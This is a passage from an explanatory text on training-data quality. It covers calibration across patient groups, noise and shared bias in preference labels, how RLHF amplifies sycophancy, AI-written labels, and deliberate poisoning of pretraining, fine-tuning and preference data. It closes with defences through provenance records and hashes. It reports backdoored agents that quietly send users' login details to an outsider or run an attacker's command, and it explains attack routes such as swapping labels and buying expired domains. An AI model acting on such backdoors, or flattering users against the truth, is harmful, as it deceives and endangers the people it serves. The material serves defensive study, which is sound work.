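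In the brain-volume study, group-wise calibration brought coverage up to the target by widening the intervals for under-covered groups. It did less well on the survey data. Coverage for Black college graduates rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, but it also rose for groups already above the target, and the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups grew. The paper attributes the weaker result to the small number of calibration cases in some groups and to differences in the model's confidence between groups.

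With 30 children, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 28th lowest score. Only two scores lie above it, so one unusual child can move it considerably. Its actual coverage would vary between samples of 30 with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's forecasts, calibrating each group separately shrank the interval for one rare group to as little as a fifth of the usual width, and the interval missed many of the group's true values. The study's own method avoids this by never setting a group's threshold below the one for all patients.

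Collecting enough cases from a small group can take a lot of data. If 3% of patients belong to a group, a random sample needs about 33,000 patients to include 1,000 of them. Sampling each group deliberately takes fewer cases, but 12 groups of 1,000 still require 12,000 labelled cases. A hospital that did this would have a larger share of children in its file than among its patients, so it would have to reweight the cases before using the same file to set a single threshold for everyone.

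### Random errors in preference data

Many developers use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then tune the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses *A* and *B* have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%. If 90% of people prefer *A*, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

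Now suppose that careless raters or a software fault flip 20% of the labels at random. *A* is recorded as the winner when a rater prefers it and the label is not flipped (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or when a rater prefers *B* and the label is flipped (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). *A* therefore wins 74% of the recorded comparisons instead of 90%, and the learned gap is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, slightly less than half of the original. *A* still scores higher, as it would with any flip rate below 50%, but an irrelevant feature that favours *B* can more easily outweigh its smaller advantage.

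Wu measured this by swapping labels in HH-RLHF. The average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small reward model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. The usual quality check, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners preserved most of the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the closest contests nearly destroyed it. Real raters are more likely to err on close contests, so experiments that flip labels at random may make preference data look more robust than it is.

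### Biases that raters share

Random errors partly cancel out as a dataset grows, but a bias that most raters share does not. If raters tend to choose responses that agree with the user, a larger dataset only teaches the reward model that preference more precisely.

Tuning can then amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of tuning that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where *r* is the response's reward and β is the strength of the tuning, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 1, the odds of an endorsement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × *e* = 0.68, so the model endorses the belief in 40% of its answers. With β =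 2, it does so in 65%.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took many questions containing a user's mistake and had public reward models score 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then increased agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

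Reward models can also exaggerate mild tendencies in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a widely used training set. When only one response used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On specially written pairs that differed mainly in structure, the models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. The two figures come from different pairs, so they don't measure the exaggeration exactly. People also liked structure on the specially written pairs. The models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, where they went against the majority of raters more than half the time.

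A bias toward length is difficult to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to choose longer responses and that tuning greatly amplifies this tendency. It also reports that two common corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer response.

### Who the raters were

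Bias may also come from the choice of raters or their instructions. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses without a definition of harm, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), so each worker's idea of harm entered the data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), about 20% of the annotators for programming tasks came from India, compared with under 3% for general tasks. A model tuned on such data may learn its preferences in code and conversation from different populations.

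For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people chosen to represent the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that expressed different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone in mourning. Their choices varied widely within each country. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and individualist side, in a range that included only 41% of the participants.

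Recruiting more representative raters would not fully solve this, because raters usually choose among responses that a model has written. In 60% to 80% of cases, four ordinary responses from one model included none on the traditional side of a given scale, so raters could not have chosen one. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional option from 15% to 60%. The researchers used this technique to collect a new public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

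Differences between groups do not appear in every study. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected ten judgements on each of many everyday situations from a pool of 550 raters. On average, all the demographic groups it recorded were about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait. These averages could hide opposite differences that cancel out, but they are a reason not to assume that every group has its own preferences.

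### Labels written by AI models

AI models now write many of these labels because they are much cheaper than people. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a human preference judgement costs from about $1 to more than $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. The gap is similar for simple labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, human labels cost 8.3 cents per comment, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

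In *RMB* (2024), AI judges matched human choices 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the task. But that comparison used only cases on which all three human raters agreed, which are probably the easiest. Human raters agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgements and 86% of harmlessness judgements, so an AI judge that matches them 76% of the time on the easy cases is not clearly better than a human rater.

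Mistakes that several AI models share are a more serious problem. Suppose three models label the hospital's scans as healthy or ill, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of scans. If they all mislabel the same scans, the vote is wrong on 10%, and the labels look reliable because the models agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

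A related bias can hide the damage from engineers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tuned copies of a small model on answers written by different AI models, then used the same AI models to judge the copies. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each gave the copy trained on its own answers a win rate about 24% above the two judges' average for that copy. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. An engineer who uses one model both to write the labels and to grade the result may therefore see an improvement that an unrelated judge would not.

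In the most extreme case, a model writes its own labels. Some developers have a model answer a question many times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward the attempts that match. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a case in which only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This was because when the most common answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it and so correctly received no reward. That model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 12.9 to 40.2. In another case, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising, so the training record would have suggested that the model was improving.

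People who review an AI model's labels may not provide an independent check. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that those who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster, felt more confident, and shifted their labels towards the model's. A hospital that wants to know how accurate its AI-written diagnoses are should have radiologists label some scans without seeing the AI's diagnoses.

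### One standard or many

If 60 of 100 people prefer a short answer and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, the label is "short" and the other 40 people's preference is not recorded. A group that makes up 10% of the raters and disagrees with everyone else is outvoted every time, so its preferences never appear in the labels, much as the hospital's average hid the poor coverage for children.

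Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training the models on every individual judgement did not solve this. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response were better at telling disputed pairs from settled ones. Dogah's experiments with temperature scaling showed that disagreement also carries information about confidence.

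There are sometimes good reasons to impose a single standard. Whether a patient has pneumonia is a matter of fact, so a radiologist who misses it has made an error, not expressed a minority preference. A company may also want its chatbot to refuse the same dangerous request from everyone, even if raters disagree about it. And a dataset that accurately records what people like will include their liking for agreement, which will make the model worse if most raters prefer a pleasant falsehood to a correction.

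The choice should therefore depend on whether something other than the raters' opinions could settle the question. A laboratory test can settle a diagnosis, but no test can settle how long an answer about necklaces should be. Dataset makers can leave the choice open by keeping each rater's judgement, which lets others compute a majority later. Nobody can recover the individual judgements from a majority label alone. The original releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contained only combined labels, and HelpSteer2 also left out the examples on which raters disagreed most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could publish the individual judgements only because the datasets' creators had kept them.

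## Deliberate poisoning of fine-tuning and preference data

An attacker can choose which records to change and what the model should learn from them, so a few altered records can do more harm than the same number of accidental errors. The attacker doesn't need to interfere with the training process, because fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded responses more likely, whether or not those responses have been altered.

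Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on 10,000 genuine conversations with patients, and an intruder adds 300 in which the patient uses an odd phrase and the reply recommends a particular clinic. All 300 train the model to link the phrase with the clinic, and almost nothing counteracts this because no genuine conversation contains the phrase. If the 300 replies claimed instead that antibiotics cure colds, every genuine conversation about colds would counteract them.

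### Four aims and the access they need

An attacker may want to plant a backdoor, slant a model's answers on some subject, weaken its safety behaviour, or simply make it worse.

Recent work on backdoors concerns agents, which are language models that run commands on a user's computer. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned small agents to send the user's login details to an outsider once the computer's date reached a chosen year. The agents did so on at least 99.6% of requests while also doing the work the user had asked for, and at the standard setting their replies never mentioned it. The attacker here trains and publishes the model, and so controls all of its data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies assume an outside attacker can alter at most 5% of the data, because altering more might alert the model's builder.

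Poisoned data can slant a model's output whenever a particular subject comes up, without any other trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who can only post comments on public web pages. They trained models on text that included invented exchanges promoting one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these exchanges made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model.

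A few fine-tuning examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' quantization experiments, ten harmful examples raised a chat model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to more than 70%. But Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless examples can also weaken safety, so a loss of safety does not prove that anyone attacked the data.

To damage a model's behavior in general, an attacker usually needs to control a larger share of the data, as a contractor who writes many of the examples might. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe once 10% of its fine-tuning examples were wrong, and extremely unreliable once more than half were wrong.

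### A nearly constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison a dataset of 260 billion tokens. Researchers used to describe the poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger datasets were safer. At 0.1%, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison that dataset.

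Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Some of the text contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest model.

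Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same batch. They suspect that to learn the trigger, the model has to make a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each update includes.

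The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on ordinary benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

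The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to making a model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against assuming that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data, which is a more complex behaviour in a much larger model. Gibberish doesn't depend on the user's request, but an agent that steals login details must still carry out that request correctly. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

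Pallakonda and colleagues' agents varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor reached their 90% success threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training errors were almost identical.

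### When the share matters

In the same runs, the poisoned share of the data had no consistent effect on whether the backdoor took hold. Even 750 poisoned examples that made up 49% of the data could fail to plant it. But the share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. An attacker therefore needs enough poison to plant the behaviour, but not so much that the model also shows it without the trigger.

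Clean data can even strengthen an attack. For *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on only these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, a copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

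Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, a formula that adds up the effects of several features. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Regularization, a preference for small weights, then favours the stronger feature. Suppose the task has strength 2, the trigger has strength 1, and their weights *a* and *b* must satisfy

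$$2a + b = 1$$

The solution with the smallest sum of squares is *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. The task contributes 0.8 and the trigger only 0.2, so the trigger has little effect in an unrelated conversation. Clean lists without the trigger add the condition 2*a* = 0, which gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the trigger accounts for the whole effect.

With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the attack was strongest when 30% were poisoned (58.7% German answers) and failed when all were. Clean data also strengthened an attack on a small image classifier. After training on 500 marked and mislabelled digits, the classifier misread 9.8% of other digits when they carried the mark. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the mark raised this to 60.5%. However, one Gemma model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, and clean data could not make up for too few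 poisoned examples. Still, an inspector who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

This may also help explain Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results. For every harmful request that included the trigger and got a compliant answer, their data had one that lacked the trigger and got a refusal. The model could learn from those refusals to comply only when the trigger was present, and their number grew with the number of poisoned examples.

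The share of poisoned data matters more when there is no trigger. Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the extent of this in GPT-4o depended on the share of wrong answers in the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the training earlier usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

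Some experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the dataset. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that worked poorly when 1% of the data was poisoned became reliable at about 5%. In a dataset of fixed size, that increase also means about five times as many poisoned examples.

### Two theories of scale

Two theoretical papers from 2026 help to explain these differences. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik ask how strong a trigger must be when only a share π of the data is poisoned. For an image, the strength α could be the visibility of a mark. They compare a model whose internal features stay fixed during training with one that learns new features, as modern networks do:

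$$\alpha_{\text{fixed}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the fixed model but only about three times as strong for the learning model. The learning model can develop a detector for the trigger, which then disproportionately affects the answer. In both cases, accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes.

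Seddik and Seddik present this as consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned records needed is nearly constant, but it does not fully explain that finding. If clean data increased a hundredfold and the number of poisoned records stayed the same, their formula would still require a trigger three times as strong to have the same effect. Souly and colleagues saw no such loss of effect.

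Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study general damage instead of backdoors. In their experiments with language models, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text followed a power of the poisoned share ε:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training. One proposed explanation for such exponents comes from a simpler regression problem in which each example carries information about one of many separate quantities. If there are only a few clean examples for each quantity, a single poisoned one can badly distort the estimate, and the poisoned share determines how many quantities are affected. If clean examples are plentiful, they outweigh the poisoned ones for every quantity. In one calculated case, *a* is 0.5 when clean data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful,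 so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original level reduces the damage to a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second.

The number of poisoned examples plausibly matters most when the clean data contain nothing about the planted behaviour, and their share of the dataset matters most when the clean data contradict it. Genuine conversations can outweigh false advice about colds, but not a link to a phrase they never contain. Neither paper proves this for language models.

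### Effects after later training

Developers usually keep training a model after the stage at which an outsider could have poisoned its data. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and that later fine-tuning removed the effects of their pretraining attacks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

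Graf and colleagues measured how much of the slant towards a company survived fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. The table gives the percentage-point increase in preference for the favoured company when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
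| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models learned the slant about as well as the smaller ones but kept less of it. The remaining effect in the two largest models is so small that it would be hard to notice in practice.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how many comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters used for Olmo 3. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. They did not post anything on real websites, whose protection against automated comments might lower the rate. The figure of 250 comes from experiments with gibberish. They also tested having an AI model rewrite the collected text, which removed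 the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

Size had the opposite effect in a study of agents, where the attack succeeded more often on larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, or about 500,000 documents. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The trigger was ordinary text that might already be in a user's request, such as a company's name in a file path. It made the finished agent run a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if at least one produced the command. The success rate was 13.1% for the model with 600 million parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion.

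The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. In a single series of runs with that trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced the rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. A run with twenty times as many documents reached 0.8%, so differences this small are probably due to chance. These results show that an agent backdoor can survive a full course of clean training, but they don't support the idea that 250 documents would plant a reliable one.

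The two studies' results may differ because of what the later training covered. Chat data contain many balanced answers to ordinary questions, which could weaken a preference for one company but are unlikely to correct a false rule about a particular file path. Poisoned documents that stated this rule as fact were far more effective than sample conversations that demonstrated it (92.7% versus 3.2% success for the largest model). Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, and Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command. In Li and colleagues' tests of fine-tuning attacks, success varied greatly between models and did not rise steadily with size.

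### Altered comparisons

An attacker can poison preference data without adding any false text, just by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a pair of genuine responses.

If developers use a reward model, a swapped label trains it to score the worse response higher, and the chatbot then learns to produce more responses like it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) studies, trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model, by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

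Swapped labels can do a lot of harm if they all concern the same subject. Suppose a set of 10,000 comparisons includes 50 about a certain drug, and raters preferred the accurate answer in 45 of them. An attacker who swaps 40 of those 45 labels alters only 0.4% of the data. But the accurate answer now wins only 5 of the 50 comparisons, so training favours the inaccurate one as strongly as it would have favoured the accurate one. The swaps would hardly affect the result of an overall accuracy check.

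Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate the effect of each swap in a simplified version of DPO. Let *p* be the probability that the model currently gives to response A being better than B. If the label says A, training pushes the weights towards A with a force proportional to 1 − *p*. If someone has swapped the label, it pushes towards B with a force proportional to *p*. The difference is

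$$(1-p) - (-p) = 1$$

so a swap always shifts the push by the same amount, whatever the model has already learned. An attacker who can read the dataset and edit its labels can therefore search for a small group of swaps whose effects add up to the desired change. The same calculation can help a defender, because it sometimes proves that no group of a given size would be enough. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need a large number of them.

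Tests of defences often use simpler attacks. *TPO* (2026), for example, swaps labels either at random or on the pairs with the clearest winners. Wu's experiments showed that swapping the clearest pairs does a reward model relatively little harm. A defence that passes such a test may still fail against an attacker who picks the pairs more carefully.

A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it often. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons used for DPO rewarded unrequested negative remarks about AI whenever the subject came up. On new prompts, a Pythia model made such remarks 30% of the time and a Qwen model 7%. The paper concludes that the preference carries over only partly from ranking two given responses to writing new ones. Both models still improved on the benchmark a developer would use to decide whether to keep the data.

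### Poisoning through user feedback

Some companies tune their chatbots on users' votes, which lets users influence the training data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user with no special access could exploit this. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the user can prompt it until it gives the desired answer and then vote for it. After preference tuning on such votes, the model gave other users invented facts and false financial news, and tended to write insecure code for them.

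The attack works only if the company trains on the votes. Other users' votes might outweigh the attacker's if the false claim is about a popular subject, but probably not if nobody else asks about the subject.

A single false report can also add several poisoned examples to the training data. Some safety filters learn from a small number of reported attacks, which a language model expands into many similar training examples. In the set-up of *Rapid Poison* (2026), each report produces three or four examples, so an attacker can poison up to 1% of a 6,000-example training set with only 18 false reports.

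### Known attempts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is a public attempt to poison other people's models. Its website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that the project wants to "inflict damage" on it. According to Landymore, an anonymous member told the news site The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. The member called the project a weapon and argued that regulation alone could no longer stop the technology. Artists had earlier used software that hides disruptive data in their images to deter AI companies from copying their work.

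Poison Fountain is clearly intended to damage models, but Landymore names no model that it has damaged in an article published about a week after the launch. The small number of documents used in Souly and colleagues' experiments is also a poor guide to the project's chances, because those documents linked a rare trigger to a chosen response, while Poison Fountain supplies code with errors in it. A model trained on web pages also learns from a great deal of correct code, so the faulty code would probably have to make up a substantial share of the total to do much harm.

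## Records of where data came from

The provenance of data is the record of where it came from and who changed it. If an intruder swaps the labels on 40 preference pairs, the file will still look normal, but it will no longer match the one the raters submitted. Anyone with a trustworthy record of the original can detect the change without knowing how the attack works.

### One calibration file from export to use

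Provenance checks usually rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. The same contents always give the same code, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the code begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, it begins with ef537f25. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

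Suppose the hospital keeps this record for its calibration file:

| Date | What happens | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The data manager exports 520 scans from February, with the radiologists' written reports | Source, dates, selection rule, hash A |
| 3 March | A program extracts a diagnosis from each report | Program and version, hash B |
| 5 March | A script removes 20 duplicate scans | The script, hash C |
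| 9 March | Two radiologists reread the scans and correct 14 diagnoses | Their names, the 14 changes, hash D |
| 16 March | The engineer checks the file and fits the temperature | Result of the check, the temperature |

An intruder who can edit the record as well as the data can replace the old hash with the hash of the altered file. Each person therefore signs their entry. A digital signature is a code that the signer's software computes from the hash with a secret key. Others can check it with the matching public key but cannot produce it. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revision. Their advice covers data for pretraining, fine-tuning and learning from human preferences. They also recommend an append-only log, where people can add entries but not remove them.

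On 16 March, the engineer's software computes the file's hash again and compares it with hash D. If the two match and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the file since the radiologists signed it. If they don't match, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. The engineer must use the latest entry. Otherwise an intruder could put back the 5 March version, which has a genuine hash and signature but still contains the 14 wrong diagnoses.

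| Problem | Does the comparison on 16 March detect it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes 50 diagnoses on 12 March | Yes |
| Someone deletes the program's worst mistakes on 12 March | Yes |
| A disk fault damages one scan on 12 March | Yes |
| Software saves the scans in another format on 12 March, with no visible difference | Yes, as a false alarm |
| Someone deletes the worst mistakes before the export on 2 March | No |
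| The extraction program misreads "no sign of pneumonia" and the radiologists miss it | No |
| All the patients are adults, but the hospital will use the program on children | No |
| A radiologist deliberately signs a wrong diagnosis | No, though the record names the signer |
| A compromised tool alters its own copy of the data after the check | No |

The hash can reveal only changes made after someone first computed it. Legitimate changes also alter the hash, so a difference between hashes B and C is not evidence of either honesty or fraud. A colleague can check the script's changes by running it on version B and seeing whether the result has hash C. Nobody can rerun the radiologists' judgement in this way, but a reviewer can compare versions C and D, confirm that exactly 14 diagnoses differ, and reread those 14 scans instead of all 500.

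A single hash for the whole file shows only that something has changed. With a separate hash for each scan, the engineer can find the altered scans and perhaps keep the rest. The list of hashes needs a signature, because otherwise an intruder could delete a scan together with its hash.

### Honest lists of changing pages

The hospital stores its own scans, but makers of large image collections often can't distribute copies because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so they publish web addresses with captions instead. Website owners only rent their domain names, so an attacker can buy expired ones and take control of the pages without changing the published list.

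Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this risk in ten collections. In 2022, between 0.29% and 6.48% of each collection's images were on expired domains, and older collections generally had more of them. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day of its release, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

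To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their own servers returned only error messages. They also simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images. Replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) without changing their captions made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

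The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. One domain in Conceptual Captions, an older collection, had a new owner and different images, but the new owner was a domain dealer who used it to show advertisements.

Hashes solve the problem of changing owners if the maker hashes each image when collecting it and every user's download program discards images that don't match. Two of the collections already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Another maker had published hashes of the addresses and captions, which don't protect the images. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six collections added SHA-256 hashes of the images themselves. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large collections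 that appeared after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

Strict checking can throw out usable data because web pages also change for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who kept only the matching images would lose 62% of those still available, though most of the discarded images had probably only been resized or saved in another format. The remaining images might also be less representative, since sites that never change their images may differ from sites that do.

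A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images with harmless changes. But it offers little protection, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

An engineer who needs only 1,000 images for calibration can download them once, check them and keep a copy where the law allows it. This is impractical for five billion images.

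Hashes don't help against false edits made to Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, because the hash is computed from a snapshot that already contains the false text. Carlini and colleagues suggest waiting before publishing a snapshot and applying corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimate that editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Of 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, which matters to anyone who compresses a multilingual model with Wikipedia text. But the estimates come from past editing records, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably prevent a large-scale attack.

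### Datasheets, metadata and bills of materials

An engineer who downloads a dataset with a valid hash still needs to know what is in it. Several kinds of documentation supply this information.

A datasheet, named after the documents that come with electronic components, gives written answers to a fixed set of questions about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they consider suitable. A data statement similarly describes the dataset's context so that readers can judge where results based on it will apply. For the hospital's file, either document would mention that all the patients were adults, which a hash cannot show.

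Software can't easily act on prose, so other formats put the same kind of information into fixed fields. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a form that programs can read. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for recording a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. A program could then reject the hospital's file if the field for patients' ages did not include children.

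A bill of materials for AI lists the components of a finished system, including models, datasets and software. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets. If someone discovers that a popular calibration text is corrupt, a company with such lists can search them for every model it compressed with that text, instead of relying on its engineers' memories.

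Content credentials attach signed information about origin and editing to an individual image or other file. The NSA and its partners recommend them for tracking media, but also quote a warning that credentials cannot show whether the content is true. For example, a signed photograph of a healthy lung may still belong to a different patient.

All these documents depend on people filling them in correctly. The agencies list missing metadata as a security risk and warn that attackers can alter metadata. If someone changed the unit of a patient's age from months to years, every number in the file would stay the same, but an 18-month-old would be listed as 18 years old. The documentation therefore needs a hash and a signature as much as the data does.

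*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) was a large audit of such records. Legal and AI experts traced the sources, licences and creators of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets, chosen because developers used them widely. The datasets came from 44 collections, so errors in one collection's records could affect many users. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the audit documented licence and attribution problems across widely used datasets, where information was often ambiguous or missing. A maker who recorded the licence carelessly may also have been careless about the labels, though a wrong licence does not itself make a label wrong.

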